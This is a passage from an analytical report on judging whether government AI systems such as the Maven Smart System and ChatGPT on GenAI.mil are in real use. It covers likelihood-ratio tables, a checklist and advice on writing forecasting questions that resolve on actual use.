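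A missing inventory entry shouldn't reduce the odds by much more than half. GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete their inventories, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report. Entries marked as deployed can also be wrong, as the Homeland Security list showed.

User counts for chatbots get a modest weight because a popular tool can still be dropped. The Air Force's NIPRGPT drew 80,000 users in its initial months as a pilot, according to *Air Force’s ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* (Albon, 2024), but the Air Force later shut it down. A large count can also hide light use. By May 2026, GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users had uploaded 6.9 million documents (CDO Magazine, 2026), or about five each in more than five months. Counts for mission systems deserve slightly more weight, because few people open targeting software out of curiosity.

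Independent checks get a much higher ratio, though an auditor might look during a trial or an unusually busy month. The "absent" ratio applies when nobody has checked. If an auditor checks and finds almost no use, a ratio of 0.1 or lower would be reasonable. Staff surveys can't identify which system people are using, so they are more helpful for setting the prior.

AI hiring and staff cuts have ratios near 1 because budgets and hiring freezes have affected both more than AI use has. Required training gets a higher ratio than sign-ups for voluntary courses because it takes up working time and signing up doesn't.

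Shutting down an old system is good evidence that an agency is using the replacement, but an agency can do it before staff have accepted the new system. For example, CDAO planned to close the old GAMECHANGER search tool while users had only a test version of the new one.

Incidents and difficult removals get the highest ratios because they are very unlikely without real use. A lack of reported incidents means very little, especially for GenAI.mil, because the Pentagon hasn't published any error rates for it, as Constantin points out.

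These ranges leave a lot of uncertainty. In the Permits Office example, the low ends of the ranges together give 67 percent and the high ends give 93 percent, even after allowing for overlap between the orders and the ATO. Reporting exactly 84 percent would suggest far more precision than the method has.

### Testing the weights on Maven

Starting in early 2023, an analyst could have used these weights to judge at each date whether the Maven Smart System was already in real use.

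| Date | New public evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | None beyond the prior | | 0.25 | 20% |
| May 2023 | An official says commanders use Maven routinely | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| November 2023 | Maven's image-recognition program becomes a program of record | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Contract with a $480 million ceiling | 1.1 | 0.55 | 35% |
| May 2025 | Ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion, with officials citing demand | 2 | 1.1 | 52% |
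| March 2026 | Reports of use in the Iran war | 15 | 16.5 | 94% |
| September 2026 | Officials report more than 100,000 users | 1.5 | 25 | 96% |

The May 2023 statement gets a low ratio because the official ran the agency in charge of the image-recognition work and may have been referring only to that work. The last user count gets a ratio below the table's range because reports from the war had already shown that the military was using Maven.

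The analyst would have been too cautious. The estimate rose no higher than about even odds until the war, though the system was already spreading across the combatant commands. An analyst who mistakenly applied the 2023 program status to the Maven Smart System would have multiplied by 4 and reached 67 percent that November, which was closer to the truth.

### Testing the weights on ChatGPT

For ChatGPT, the question is whether at least 300,000 of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel used it on the department's own platform in a normal week.

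| Date | New public evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Award of up to $200 million, with no approved product | 1.1 × 0.2 | 0.055 | 5% |
| February 2026 | Announcement that ChatGPT will join GenAI.mil | 1 | 0.055 | 5% |
| March 2026 | Almost no new money after nine months | 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT opens with IL5 approval | 2 replaces 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
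| September 2026 | GenAI.mil reports over 2 million users in a week, across all its chatbots | 1.5 | 0.74 | 43% |

The low estimates before August were right, since nobody could log in and the true figure was zero. An analyst who knew that wouldn't have needed to weight the signals.

The estimates after the launch are probably too low. They start from a prior of 20 percent, which is meant for newly announced custom systems, but ChatGPT had become a general chatbot on a popular platform. If GenAI.mil had about 1.2 million weekly users, ChatGPT needed only a quarter of them to reach 300,000. A prior of 50 percent at launch seems better, and the September figure would then raise the estimate to 60 percent. The public counts combine all the platform's chatbots, so outsiders can't yet tell which estimate was better.

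Announcements were more useful for predicting whether ChatGPT would launch on GenAI.mil than when. According to DefenseScoop, officials said in December 2025 that it would be added soon. It arrived almost nine months later.

### The danger of fitting weights to known outcomes

The Maven and ChatGPT cases also helped set the weights, so these tests can reveal obvious mistakes but can't show that the weights are right. Many different sets of weights for the table's 20 signals would fit two cases equally well.

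Adding a row for successful exercises to the table would improve the Maven result, but we would be adding it because we know Maven succeeded. The 18th Airborne Corps had reported impressive results from exercises with the system, and a row with a ratio of 2 would raise the May 2024 estimate from 35 to 52 percent. But the Pentagon has also held plenty of promising exercises with systems it later dropped, and far fewer people remember those.

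Published data allow rough estimates of a few likelihood ratios. In Brookings' figures, contractors took part in 72 percent of deployed AI use cases and about half of the rest. Contractor involvement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for deployment, but the ratio for actual use may differ.

Measuring the other ratios would take many more cases. Suppose a researcher documents 20 systems in use and 20 that aren't, and finds repeat orders for 12 of the first group and 6 of the second. The ratio is 2, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3, so repeat orders could be useless as a signal, or the true ratio could be about twice the estimate.

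Forecasters can avoid fooling themselves by writing down the weight they give each signal before they know the outcome, and by including quiet failures such as SoKat. They can then score their forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where lower is better. An 84 percent forecast scores about 0.03 if the system is in use and 0.71 if it isn't.

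### A simpler checklist

When weights are this uncertain, a checklist may work almost as well as a weighted formula. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that formulas giving every factor equal weight often predict nearly as well as ones with carefully fitted weights. Five questions, answered here as of November 2026, cover most of the useful evidence.

| Question | Maven Smart System | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil |
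|---|---|---|
| Has the agency bought more after using it? | Yes | Unclear |
| May staff use it on real data? | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone besides the vendor and the responsible office documented regular use? | Yes | No |
| Must users spend working time learning it? | Planned | No sign of it |
| Has the agency given up an older system for it? | Officials say so | No sign of it |

Maven scores between three and five, depending on how strictly the analyst treats the last two answers, and ChatGPT scores one. Two analysts could easily compare their answers and see why they disagree, which is harder with a chain of multiplied ratios. A checklist is also more difficult than a chain of ratios to adjust until it gives the answer someone wants.

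But a checklist counts an ATO as much as an independent usage check, and it treats missing information as a "no" unless the analyst records it separately. It also produces a score instead of a probability. Someone sorting 50 systems should probably start with the checklist and save the odds calculation for the few that matter most.

### Writing questions that settle on use

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets need rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. A bad question would be:

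> Will the Pentagon adopt ChatGPT by the end of 2026?

A judge could answer yes because of the June 2025 award, the February 2026 announcement or the August launch, without any evidence of regular use. News coverage wouldn't help much. A judge could cite *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, for either answer. It describes a market with "enterprise-scale adoption" but concludes that the government is still "in the experimental phase of AI".

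A better question would be:

> Will at least 300,000 different Defense Department personnel send a prompt to ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in an average week from April through June 2027? The answer depends on a figure for that period that the department, its inspector general or GAO publishes by December 31, 2027. Account totals, cumulative users and prompts to other models don't count. If nobody publishes a suitable figure, the question is void.

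This version specifies who counts, what they have to do, how often, and who supplies the number. The rule for voiding the question matters because officials are more likely to publish good news. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that ChatGPT passes the threshold, and officials publish the figure 60 percent of the time if it does and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. A published figure would have a 75 percent chance of being above the threshold, so a forecaster should answer 75 percent, even though the chance of wide use is only 50 percent.

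A regular survey avoids this problem because it is published whatever the result. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run one every quarter, which asks a nationally representative sample of workers about their use of generative AI (described in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*). Poleg uses it to show that workers in public administration report saving around 1 percent of their hours, compared with 3 to 4 percent in fields such as finance and information.

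Poleg averages three quarters because results for a single industry vary a lot from quarter to quarter. In the series for administrative, support and waste management services, the share of work hours assisted by AI went from 1.6 percent in late 2025 to 8.2 percent two quarters later, according to FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database. The answer to a question based on one quarter could depend on who happened to answer the survey. A question should also give the exact title of the series, because this one is easy to confuse with the separate series for public administration.

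Some topics are too broad for one question. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, divided the future of the Pentagon's relationship with Silicon Valley into 19 measurable events and trends. A forecaster could split "Will the Pentagon depend on AI?" into questions about weekly users, repeat orders, required training and exemptions from orders to remove a product.

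### What published forecasts count as adoption

Most published forecasts about government AI cover something other than use by government staff. Page's study is one of the closest, but its measures of business between the Pentagon and technology companies tracked only deals. Forecasters expected the Pentagon's yearly contracts with five large technology companies to reach $1.4 billion by mid-2024, and the number of Defense Innovation Unit projects transitioning from prototype to rise from 11 in 2020 to about 20 in 2023. Those numbers wouldn't show whether anyone used what the Pentagon bought, even if the forecasts were perfect.

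*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. One of its questions uses a much better measure, the share of US work hours that workers do with help from generative AI. The figure comes from the survey by Bick and his colleagues, or a similar study that an expert panel chooses. A small prediction market borrowed the question, and its page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, reports that the experts predicted 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030. Traders there gave a 38 percent chance that the 2027 figure would be between 5 and 10 percent, and about a 46 percent chance that it would be higher.

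That forecast covers the whole economy. Frequent use is less common among public employees, so a forecast for government should start somewhat below 8 percent for 2027. It would still not help predict the use of any particular system.

Other forecasts treat the government as a builder or regulator of AI. In IAPS's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, workshop participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI system at a very advanced level. Subject experts averaged 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked when a major government would restrict the release of a model, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes questions on AI legislation and export controls. Government staff could use AI heavily or hardly at all whether or not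 any of these things happened.

Expert forecasts have general weaknesses too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that question wording, the choice of experts and the first number people see can affect the answers. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly, as Murphy and colleagues do, may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

Growth rates also depend on the definition. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) calculates that business adoption of AI grew about 27 percent a year in an EU data series and 52 percent in a shorter OECD series, and warns against merging such figures into a single index. It counts a company as using AI if the company applies AI in at least one function, and as having integrated AI only if AI is part of the company's recurring processes.
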